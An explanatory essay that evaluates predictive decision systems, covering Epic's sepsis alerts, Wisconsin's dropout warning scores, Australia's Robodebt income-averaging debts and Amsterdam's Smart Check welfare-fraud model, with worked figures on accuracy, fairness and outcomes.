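At a threshold of 6, following the alert is the best of the three options only if t is between about 5.4% and 12.1%. If t is lower, false alarms do so little harm that staff should check every patient. If t is higher, false alarms do enough harm that staff should ignore the alert. A full decision curve would also change the alert threshold as t changes, but the study reports totals for only one threshold.

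The right t depends on what staff do when an alert arrives. If a nurse spends two minutes at the bedside, a false alarm does little harm and t can be low. If the alert leads straight to strong antibiotics and litres of fluid, t should be higher, because both can harm a patient who does not need them. Staff who receive many false alarms also tend to start dismissing alerts, including correct ones, which is known as alert fatigue. The formula gives every false alarm the same weight, so it does not account for this fatigue unless the analyst raises t.

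The formula also counts Grace as a success. Suppose the alert helps only the 183 patients whose antibiotics were late, and neither helps nor harms the 660 whom clinicians treated in time. The net benefit at t = 10% then drops from 4.2 to −12.9 per 1,000, and even at 5% it is −3.6. The alert breaks even only if clinicians would accept about 33 false alarms for each late-treated patient they found. Assuming no benefit for the 660 could understate the alert's value, since some of them might have been treated even earlier, but the net benefit depends heavily on which alerts count as useful.

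### The revised model

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021 and released it in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company also adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3. The new model adds together the outputs of many small decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own records. By August 2025 it was in use at 731 hospitals, although more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original.

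In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, they set each one's threshold at the score that would find 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before the patient met the definition | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
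| AUC before clinicians' first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score needed to find 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new model did better than the old one at every site, and it kept most of its accuracy when the researchers excluded scores generated after clinicians had acted. In correctly flagged patients, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order. This is good evidence that Epic fixed much of the original fault. But the thresholds differ so much between hospitals that one could not safely copy another's.

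Comparing these AUCs with the 0.63 from 2021 would exaggerate the improvement. The original model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients in the 2026 study. That study included people who visited an emergency department and went home, most of whom were easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Including them can raise the AUC substantially. Dutta and colleagues tested the revised model on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in the Boston area, where 68% of the patients went home from the emergency department. The AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through that department.

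Alert fatigue also remains a risk. Wong, Currey and colleagues calculated that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number but did not make the remaining ones more accurate. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 when counting each patient once, by their highest score, but 0.62 when counting every score separately. The second figure is closer to what a nurse experiences, because the software produces a new score several times an hour.

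The definition of sepsis causes a subtler problem. Under the version of Sepsis-3 that Wong, Currey and colleagues used, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics. If clinicians miss a case and never treat the patient, the records will show no sepsis, and a correct alert will count as a false alarm. Through decision dependence, an alert can also prompt the orders that turn a doubtful case into a recorded one. The researchers acknowledge both problems. They found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new model was introduced, which is mildly reassuring.

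Dutta and colleagues avoided the second problem by hiding the scores from staff. Excluding scores generated after orders for cultures or antibiotics did not reduce the AUC for Sepsis-3, but excluding scores generated after the first lactate test reduced it from 0.89 to 0.75. Their decision curves showed a benefit only at low values of t, where false alarms do little harm.

Even an accurate forecast of when a patient will meet the formal definition of sepsis may come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. The true gap may be smaller, because people reading about sepsis in a survey are probably quicker to suspect it than they would be on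 a busy ward. But a model that warns three hours before the patient meets the definition could still alert hours after a good doctor would have started treatment.

### Whether alerts save lives

Raji and colleagues use the Epic model as an example of why evaluators should measure changes in decisions and outcomes as well as accuracy. In 2026 Epic correctly told the journalist Anuja Vaidya that researchers had independently validated its current model in four health systems. Their study did not, however, measure whether the alerts reduced deaths.

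Dutta and colleagues knew of only one study that linked Epic's model with better outcomes. Cull and colleagues compared patients before and after a hospital introduced alerts, and found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis. But they identified sepsis from billing codes, and a hospital that starts looking harder for sepsis will record more mild cases. Suppose it used to record 100 cases and 20 deaths a year. If it now also records 50 mild cases, one of them fatal, the death rate drops from 20% to 14% even though the hospital hasn't saved any more lives.

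A larger British study, *Digital innovation in healthcare*, used the records of 718,000 patients from four NHS trusts between 2010 and 2020. The odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after the trusts introduced screening tools. Mortality had already been changing, though, and with earlier trends taken into account, the reduction was significant in two of the three trusts that had introduced a tool. Accounting for those trends makes the study stronger than a before-and-after comparison, but anything else that changed when the tools were introduced could still explain the result.

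The best evidence comes from SCREEN, a randomised trial in five Saudi hospitals. Its alert used qSOFA, a simple rule met when a patient has at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The score doesn't include doctors' orders, so prescribing antibiotics cannot by itself raise it. According to the protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the software calculated alerts on all 45 wards for two months but hid them from staff. The alerts then became visible on five more wards every two months, in random order, until every ward had them.

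*Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) compared 29,442 patients with visible alerts to 30,613 without. Those with visible alerts were significantly less likely to die in hospital within 90 days. Because wards started using the alerts in random order, the trial is much stronger evidence of causation than the other studies. Its main weakness is that patients with visible alerts tended to arrive later in the trial, which ran from 2019 to 2021, through the worst of the pandemic. The result therefore depends on how well the statisticians adjusted for time.

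The trial also tested more than a score, because nurses and doctors had to acknowledge each alert and, according to NEJM Journal Watch, the wards trained staff in how to respond. It compared alerts with no alerts, so the result does not show that a more accurate model would save more lives.

Regulators have begun to clear more elaborate systems. *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, published by Health IT Outcomes in May 2026, is the company's announcement that American regulators had cleared its product. Such clearance generally requires a maker to show that a device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale, which is a lower standard than showing that it prevents deaths. Hospitals could test Epic's revised model in a trial like SCREEN, since Mass General Brigham has already run the model with its scores hidden from staff.

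## School dropout warnings that did not raise graduation

Early warning systems search school records, such as absences and test scores, for pupils who may leave without a diploma, so that staff can help them in time. About half of the American schools that answered a federal survey had one by the 2014–15 school year. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues evaluated one such system using nearly a decade of records in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023). It ranked pupils well by risk, but they found no clear evidence that its warnings raised graduation rates, though they could not rule out a sizeable benefit.

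### Wisconsin's system

About 90% of Wisconsin's pupils finish high school in four years, but in 2019–20 the rate was over 94% for white pupils and 75% for Black pupils. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) reports that in 2011 the state's education department asked for $20 million to send directly to struggling districts. The governor refused the request and cut nearly $800 million from school funding. In 2012 the department instead launched software called the Dropout Early Warning System.

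Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) estimates each pupil's chance of graduating on time, on a scale from 0 to 100. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* lists the inputs as the previous year's attendance, suspensions, changes of school and test results, plus the pupil's school and demographic details. The system covered 225,000 pupils in about 1,000 schools by 2015, according to REL Midwest's *Making Connections The State Role in EWS* (2015).

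The software labelled a pupil high-risk if the score plus a margin of error, usually about 3 points, was below 78.5. It labelled a pupil low-risk if the score minus the margin was above 78.5, and moderate-risk otherwise. About 11% of pupils were labelled high-risk and 6% moderate-risk. High-school counsellors used the labels mainly to decide which new pupils to look at first. The department called the score a starting point for inquiry and let schools choose what help to give.

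The Markup reported that nearly three quarters of the system's predictions that a pupil would not graduate on time were wrong. This is weaker evidence against the system than it seems, because the system labelled pupils high-risk if it estimated their chance of graduating at below about 75%. A pupil with a 70% chance would get the label but would probably graduate.

### What the warnings achieved

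Perdomo and colleagues studied about 215,000 pupils in the four cohorts that had received risk scores in eighth grade, at about age 13, and had since reached graduation age. Nearly 97% of the low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of the high-risk. The scores predicted on-time graduation with an AUC of 0.80.

However, the scores were badly calibrated, and more so for some groups than for others. White pupils with a score of about 35 had an 80% graduation rate, as did non-white pupils with a score of about 60. A school that worked up from the lowest score would therefore have reached white pupils before non-white pupils who were equally likely to drop out. Successful help could make the scores look too pessimistic, but the 45-point gap between a score of 35 and an 80% graduation rate is far larger than any plausible effect of the warnings.

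Comparing labelled pupils with everyone else would not reveal whether the labels helped, because the labelled pupils were at higher risk to begin with. The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just either side of a cut-off. Let u be a pupil's score plus the margin of error. A pupil with u = 78.4 got a high-risk label and one with u = 78.6 a moderate-risk label, although they were otherwise almost the same. If Y is 1 for a pupil who graduates on time and 0 for one who does not, the effect of the label at the cut-off is

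τ = E[Y(high) − Y(moderate) | u = 78.5]

To estimate τ, the researchers fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side of the 78.5 cut-off, using only pupils within one point of it, and measured the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. The method works if nothing except the label changes abruptly there.

| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval | Pupils compared |
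|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

An effect of 4.8 points would be valuable. It is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. If it applied to all roughly 7,000 high-risk pupils in each year group, about 340 more would graduate on time. But the data are also consistent with no effect or slight harm. The Markup, which saw the findings before publication, reported that the system had "no effect" on high-risk pupils, a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

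The design could also miss some benefits of the system. It measures the effect of receiving one label rather than another at a single cut-off, so it provides little evidence about pupils with much lower scores. Counsellors could also see the scores themselves, and if they treated a 75 and a 76 alike, the estimate would be zero even if both pupils got help they would otherwise have missed.

Randomised trials of other warning systems have had modest results. One assigned 73 schools in three Midwestern states to use such a system or carry on as before. After a year, according to Perdomo and colleagues, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but suspensions and the share of pupils with low average grades had not changed. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the system in this trial also reduced course failure. A year is too short to show whether more pupils graduate.

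In October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores from schools, saying it wanted to explore tools that would meet the current needs of staff and pupils.

### Why a good forecast can change nothing

A risk score can help a pupil only if someone acts differently because of it and the action works. Suppose a high-risk label raises a pupil's chance of getting a tutor from 20% to 50%, and a tutor raises the chance of graduating by 10 points. The label then raises the pupil's chance of graduating by 0.3 × 10, or 3 points. The Wisconsin study had a margin of error of nearly 7 points either way, so it could easily have missed an effect that small. If counsellors already knew who was struggling and the label raised the chance of tutoring only from 20% to 25%, the effect would be half a point, however accurate the score.

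In Wisconsin, staff may have ignored the warnings, or the help they gave pupils may not have worked. One superintendent told The Markup, "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'" The system also came without the grants that the department had originally wanted, so a school might identify 40 pupils who needed tutoring but have no money for tutors. The researchers suspect that schools lacked guidance and resources, but their study measured graduation and not the help that pupils received, so its results do not show which explanation is right.

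Data-driven advising did raise the graduation rate at Georgia State University, by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). The trial shows that a warning system with a definite response attached can raise graduation, but because the students got advice as well as a risk assessment, it does not show what the data contributed.

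### Ranking by risk or by benefit

A school that gives support to the pupils at highest risk assumes that they will benefit most, as did the care programmes that chose the sickest patients. Suppose a school has one place on a support programme and two candidates. Support would lower Marcus's risk of dropping out from 80% to 79%, perhaps because he has to earn money for his family. It would lower Nadia's risk from 40% to 25%, because she is failing one subject and a tutor could help.

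Let Y now be 1 if a pupil drops out, and let Y(0) and Y(1), as before, be the outcomes without and with help. Given a pupil's records X, the two ways of ranking are

risk = E[Y(0) | X]

benefit = E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X]

Without support, Marcus is more likely to drop out than Nadia (0.80 against 0.40), but support would reduce Nadia's risk more (by 0.15 against 0.01). Ranking pupils by risk would put Marcus first even if the forecasts were perfect. With 100 pupils like each of them and 100 support places, 120 pupils would drop out if nobody got support. Giving the places to the pupils like Marcus would reduce that to 119, while giving them to the pupils like Nadia would reduce it to 105.

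If support prevented the same share of dropouts at every level of risk, ranking pupils by risk would give the same order as ranking them by benefit. For example, a programme that prevented a quarter of dropouts at every level would lower Marcus's risk by 20 percentage points and Nadia's by 10. A school therefore needs some evidence about how benefit varies with risk, but it does not always need to estimate the benefit for each pupil.

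Estimating how much support helps pupils is harder than estimating their risk of dropping out. A school system can estimate risk from old records, but to estimate benefit it has to compare similar pupils with and without support, preferably assigned at random. In a trial of 1,000 pupils like Nadia, with half given support, the estimated benefit would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. Estimates for smaller groups would be even less precise, and a school that picked the groups with the highest estimates would partly be picking groups whose benefit was overestimated by chance.

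There is also a moral case for putting Marcus first. Raji and colleagues observe that ranking by need reflects a widely shared wish to protect the people who are worst off. They ask agencies to make that choice openly rather than inherit it from software. But if the programme does almost nothing for Marcus, giving him the place does not fulfil that wish. He needs a different programme, perhaps one that pays him to stay at school.

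Even a ranking by benefit has no effect if staff disregard it. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which some employment caseworkers saw which training programme was expected to help each jobseeker most, but largely ignored the recommendations.

### Better predictions or more places

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed a score for each pupil. They trained one model on everything in the records and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as budgets and average test scores. Of the 11% of pupils whom the full model rated least likely to graduate, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of the 11% rated lowest by the school-level model.

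The researchers argue that this difference hardly matters. If support raised every pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, it would produce as many extra graduates in either group, since both groups' graduation rates are far from 100%. This assumes that everyone benefits equally. If support instead prevented a quarter of failures to graduate, it would add about 10 graduates per 100 pupils in the full model's group (a quarter of 39) and 8 in the school-level group (a quarter of 32), so the individual data would be worth having. If support worked best for pupils who were nearly on course to graduate, the school-level group might gain more, because its pupils had better attendance and test scores.

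Choosing whole schools has other advantages. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts, and a school can spend extra money on things that can't be allocated by individual scores, such as smaller classes. Choosing schools also avoids labelling children by race, which American law lets governments do only for a compelling purpose and in a narrowly tailored way. García Mathewson (2023), in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, quotes a civil-rights lawyer who says the labels may violate the law if they stigmatise pupils without helping them. The main drawback is that a struggling pupil in a successful school gets a lower priority. The result also depends on how segregated Wisconsin's schools are, and the researchers warn against applying it to a place like New York City.

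A school district with a fixed budget may have to choose between a better prediction model and more support for pupils. In a hypothetical district, 100 of 1,000 pupils will drop out without support. The support programme has 50 places, and one in five of the future dropouts it reaches stays in school. With the current model, 20 of the 50 places go to future dropouts.

| Option | Future dropouts reached | Pupils kept in school |
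|---|---|---|
| Current model, 50 places | 20 | 4 |
| Better model, 50 places | 25 | 5 |
| Current model, 100 places | 35 | 7 |
| Current model, 50 places, support twice as effective | 20 | 8 |

Doubling the places from 50 to 100 does not double the number of future dropouts reached, because the next 50 pupils on the list are at lower risk. It still reaches more of them than the better model does with 50 places. To match it, 35 of the 50 pupils the better model selects would have to be future dropouts. Raji and colleagues cite research by Perdomo and by Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues in which widening access improved people's welfare more than better predictions did.

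A better model can be a cheaper way to keep pupils in school than adding places, even if the places would keep more pupils in school. If 50 more places cost $100,000 and the better model costs $10,000, each extra pupil kept in school costs about $33,000 through places and $10,000 through the model. A model is also cheap to copy, so a state can spread its cost over hundreds of districts, while every tutor needs a salary. Liu and colleagues cite an argument by Ludwig and colleagues that, partly for this reason, the return on public money spent on such tools can be extremely high. Better prediction is most attractive when places are expensive, the present model is poor and somebody else has already paid for a good one. It adds little when the programme can already take nearly everyone who needs it.

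*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two ways to allocate limited places. Strict ranking serves everyone in the top category before moving to the next, while weighting reserves a share of places for each category. The paper proves that under strict ranking, the ratio between two groups' chances of getting help can grow without limit as places become scarcer.

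Suppose 100 pupils are at high risk of dropping out, 80 from the city and 20 from the countryside. Another 400 are at moderate risk, 120 from the city and 280 from the countryside. Pupils in the same risk category are equally likely to drop out.

| Places and method | City pupils helped | Rural pupils helped | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300, strict ranking | 70% | 53% | 1.3 | 17 points |
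| 50, strict ranking | 20% | 3% | 6 | 17 points |
| 50, half reserved for each category | 14% | 8% | 1.8 | 6 points |

When the budget shrinks from 300 places to 50, the gap in percentage points stays the same, but a rural pupil's chance falls from three quarters of a city pupil's to one sixth. An official who monitors only the percentage-point gap would miss this change. The ratio alone does not show that strict ranking is unfair, because the city pupils in this example are at higher risk. Reserving places narrows the gap on both measures, but it helps 25 high-risk pupils instead of 50. Whether that is worthwhile depends again on how much each category benefits.

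### The case against predictive optimization

Some critics think that problems like Wisconsin's are typical of a whole class of systems. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) defines this class as systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future, where the prediction is then used to make a decision about that individual, and raises seven objections to them.

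- **Intervention and prediction.** A good forecast may not lead to a good decision. A pupil may be likely to leave school because the family is moving to another city, in which case tutoring will not help.
- **Target and goal.** The two rarely match. A company that hires people for their predicted sales will overlook whether they help their colleagues.
- **Changed populations.** Models often meet people unlike those in their training data. In some places that use one American bail tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind it, so the tool overstates the danger.
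- **Limits to prediction.** Social outcomes are hard to forecast by any method. A simple model with two inputs predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool with access to 137.
- **Unequal errors.** If two groups have different rates of an outcome, a calibrated but imperfect score cannot in general give them equal false-positive rates. Changing the algorithm cannot remove that conflict.
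- **Contestability.** People need explanations and appeals, which cost money and so reduce the savings that developers promise.
- **Goodhart's law.** Borrowers open store cards to improve their credit scores, which does not make them better able to repay.

Wang and colleagues conclude from these objections that such a system is illegitimate by default and that its developer should have to show otherwise. They do not offer a full theory of legitimacy, but they require at minimum that a system achieve the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers claim, because the public accepted it on that basis. The abstract of the 2024 journal version is slightly milder. In it, they say that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms", and they still place the burden of proof on developers.

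To test the argument, the researchers read 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 possible examples. From those still in use and documented well enough to criticise, they chose eight based on the severity of the decision and how widely institutions used the system. The eight include COMPAS, the Allegheny screening tool, Impact Pro, and Navigate, which predicts college dropout. The others cover hiring, loans, life insurance and suicide risk. The researchers judged that all seven objections applied to all eight systems.

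This is good evidence that the same problems recur in very different fields, but it can't show how common they are. The researchers picked the eight systems deliberately, and some of the best-documented systems are well documented because critics had already investigated them. Even a random sample could have missed exceptions. If 13 of the 47 systems were free of a particular flaw, a random eight would miss all 13 about 6% of the time. The essay *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, which introduced the work to a wider audience, nevertheless says that the entire category is probably flawed in similar ways.

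The evidence for individual systems is also uneven. Of the 56 judgments, 34 rest on what the researchers call partial or circumstantial evidence. They attribute many of these to secretive companies and a lack of research, and deny that the evidence is weak. Secrecy justifies demanding disclosure, but it does not establish that a flaw exists. The table also does not record how large each flaw is, so a system with seven small flaws looks the same as one with seven disastrous flaws.

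The general case depends more on reasoning than on the sample. Every developer must choose a target, gather past data and turn a forecast into a decision, and each step can introduce one of the flaws. This is a reason to check every system for all seven flaws, but it does not show that every system does more harm than good.

### Replies to the argument

Human decisions have many of the same faults. A counsellor who chooses pupils for tutoring also guesses who will drop out, may confuse the pupils most at risk with those tutoring would help most, and probably gives no reasons to those who miss a place. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgment is noisy, costly and biased. Narayanan, one of the four researchers, concedes in a later essay, *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), that ordinary job interviews don't work very well either. Written rules have problems too.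 Liu and colleagues cite Johnson and Zhang's study of priority lists for housing vouchers. Those lists mixed help for the sick with preference for local residents and old ideas about who deserves assistance.

These comparisons weaken the claim that an algorithm is illegitimate because it is flawed. If a tool makes half as many serious mistakes as the staff it assists, its false advertising is a reason to punish the seller but not necessarily to withdraw the tool. Wang and colleagues partly allow for this, saying that a system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms. They also reply that simple scoring formulas people can work out by hand often predict about as well as machine learning, and that the public can argue about them. For example, when COVID-19 vaccines were first in short supply, American officials set priorities by age and occupation, and anyone could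 understand and dispute the order.

Developers can also test for some of the flaws and correct them. An analyst can check calibration by group, and a trial can measure whether decisions improve. Obermeyer and colleagues reduced the bias in care-management software by changing its target. Wang and colleagues agree that such changes help, but add that each one moves a system slightly away from their definition of predictive optimization. This makes their thesis harder to refute, because a system may no longer count as a counterexample once its developer has fixed the problems. It also makes the thesis narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it does not rule out systems that predict outcomes and have good evidence behind them.

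Georgia State's advising programme raised graduation, and in the Colorado trial children came to less harm when child-protection workers could see a risk score. In both cases, staff combined the data with their own knowledge and had help to offer. The results therefore support giving scores to skilled staff more than they support making decisions by score alone, which critics of predictive optimization most want to stop.

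As one alternative, Wang and colleagues propose partial lotteries, in which everyone who meets a basic standard has an equal chance of a scarce place. A school that drew lots among pupils at similar risk would treat them evenly. It would also help to fill the gap in the evidence, because comparing the winners with the others would show whether the school's support worked.

The researchers warn that measuring effects can take years, which is true of graduation, but Wisconsin ran its system for eleven years. The first eighth-graders in the study received their scores in 2013–14 and were due to graduate in 2018. If the department had withheld the labels from a random half of schools in 2013–14, then by 2018, five years before it withdrew the system, it could have had a much clearer answer about whether the labels raised graduation rates.

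## Welfare debts and fraud checks in Australia and Amsterdam

A person wrongly suspected of taking too much in welfare benefits can lose money, wait weeks for a payment or hear from a debt collector, whereas a wrong dropout warning may bring a pupil help they did not need. Australia sent debt notices to hundreds of thousands of people using a calculation that government lawyers had already questioned. Amsterdam spent years testing a model for choosing which benefit applications to investigate, then abandoned it.

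### How Robodebt created debts

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. Benefits in Australia depend on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which claimants declared to the Department of Human Services. Employers reported pay to the tax office for longer periods, often a whole year. A computer compared the two records, and the department told claimants to explain any discrepancy online. If they did not reply, or if they agreed with the employer's total, the system generally divided that total evenly among the fortnights and charged them for any benefit that the averaged income would have ruled out.

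Suppose Leah earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, or A$13,000 over 13 fortnights. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly declares that she is earning nothing. Averaging spreads the A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$500 in each. If claimants may keep the first A$150 of earnings and lose 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that, the system calculates an overpayment of

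0.5 × (500 − 150) = A$175 a fortnight

Over 13 fortnights this comes to A$2,275, and the scheme's 10% penalty raises it to about A$2,500. Leah owes nothing.

Omar earns A$500 in every fortnight of the year, claims benefits in the same 13 fortnights as Leah and declares no income. He really was overpaid A$2,275. His annual earnings and declarations are the same as Leah's, so no calculation based on those two records can distinguish their cases, and doing so requires payslips or an employer's detailed records.

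The errors also tend to go against claimants. People claim when they are earning little, so their average fortnightly income over the year is usually higher than what they earned in the fortnights they claimed for. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students are especially likely to have uneven earnings within a tax year, because the tax year and the academic year don't line up.

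Robodebt used no machine learning, and the lawyer Raymond Sun notes in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* that it was not technically an AI system. People wrote its rules, which stayed the same until somebody changed them. The later public inquiry therefore called the system "extremely rigid", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. A more sophisticated program would have had the same trouble with Leah and Omar if it had used the same records.

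### What the Royal Commission found

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, heard 115 witnesses. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview, which describes how the scheme changed a slower process. The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but it used discrepancies only to choose about 20,000 files a year for review. An officer then read each file, contacted the claimant and, if necessary, required the employer to supply details. Robodebt was meant to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years with as little staff involvement as possible. The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

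The change reversed the burden of proof. Officers had previously gathered evidence that a debt existed, but claimants now had to show that it did not, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. The department had told them on its website to keep payslips for six months, and some former employers had gone out of business. Other claimants logged on and confirmed their correct annual earnings without being warned that the system would average them.

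The scheme also lacked a legal basis. The law tied benefits to actual fortnightly income, and in 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had advised that averaging might not be consistent with it. Officials told ministers in February 2015 that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and said no legislation was necessary. Further warnings followed:

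- In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister about wrong debts, unjustified penalties and the difficulty of finding old records.
- Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals set aside a number of debts because averaging could not prove them. The department corrected those people's cases and carried on averaging everyone else's income.
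- In August 2018 outside solicitors wrote in a draft opinion that the law did not permit averaging. Officials never had the draft put into final form.
- In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached much the same conclusion.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, could have stopped the scheme earlier. During the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation, officials first supplied only a newer opinion in favour of averaging. When pressed, they handed over the 2014 advice with an explanation that the commission found untrue. The Ombudsman accepted in a report that the debts were accurate on the available information, and ministers cited the report against critics for two years. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before the Federal Court declared that averaged tax data could not establish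 a debt.

Officials had also ignored evidence from their own trials. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have expected to decide most cases by averaging. It launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots or testing the screens on users. It went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

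The department could have run a better test with little extra work. Officers had already reviewed thousands of files using detailed evidence from employers, so the department could have calculated the averaged debt for each of those people and compared it with the real one. The test would probably have understated the share of false debts, because officers had picked the files with the strongest signs of overpayment, but it should still have revealed people like Leah.

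The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and cancelled debts totalling A$1.751 billion. Counts of those affected vary. Australian Greens' *Robodebt* says 453,000 people received debts, while Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the mothers of people who died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the commission. The commission's overview concluded that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money."

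SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a judge approved a second compensation settlement of A$548.5 million in June 2026, on top of an earlier A$112 million. About 125,000 people will share A$475 million of it, an average of A$3,800 each. Parliament passed a bill in September to exclude the payments from benefit income tests, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), and AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* says the government planned to have the money paid by the end of 2026. SBS News reports that the scheme cost more than A$2.4 billion in total, which is roughly the cancelled debts plus the two settlements.

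### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In the Netherlands, the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of defrauding the childcare benefits system over six years. It had used an algorithm to build risk profiles. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. Families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, describes how Amsterdam tried to do better.

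When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors among them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought up to 125 residents would avoid debt collection, because it would catch mistakes before overpaying them.

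The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file, but left out gender, nationality and age. It also avoided postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which in its simplest form adds a separate contribution from each input:

score = starting value + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

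Each f is a curve learned from the data, so staff can see how much an applicant's assets or addresses raised the score. This is much harder with many other machine-learning models. The score was then converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.56 led to further investigation.

The target was less clear than the formula. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model predicted whether an application was "investigation worthy", a label the city admitted depended on subjective judgment. The model learned partly from the authorities' own decisions, as with foster-care placement in Allegheny County. More than half of the training cases carried this label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

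The city asked its Participation Council, a panel of benefit recipients and their advocates, for advice. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, the council objected that using age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, that the city lacked democratic control over its algorithms, and that searching everyone's personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate. The city addressed the first objection by dropping age and some other inputs, but it continued with the project without resolving the other two, which concerned whether to build the model at all.

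### Four measures of unfairness

The city ran the first version of the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged more men than women. The city then checked its caseworkers for bias too and found that they erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging more women and more Dutch citizens.

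Whether a model treats two groups equally depends on what one counts. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

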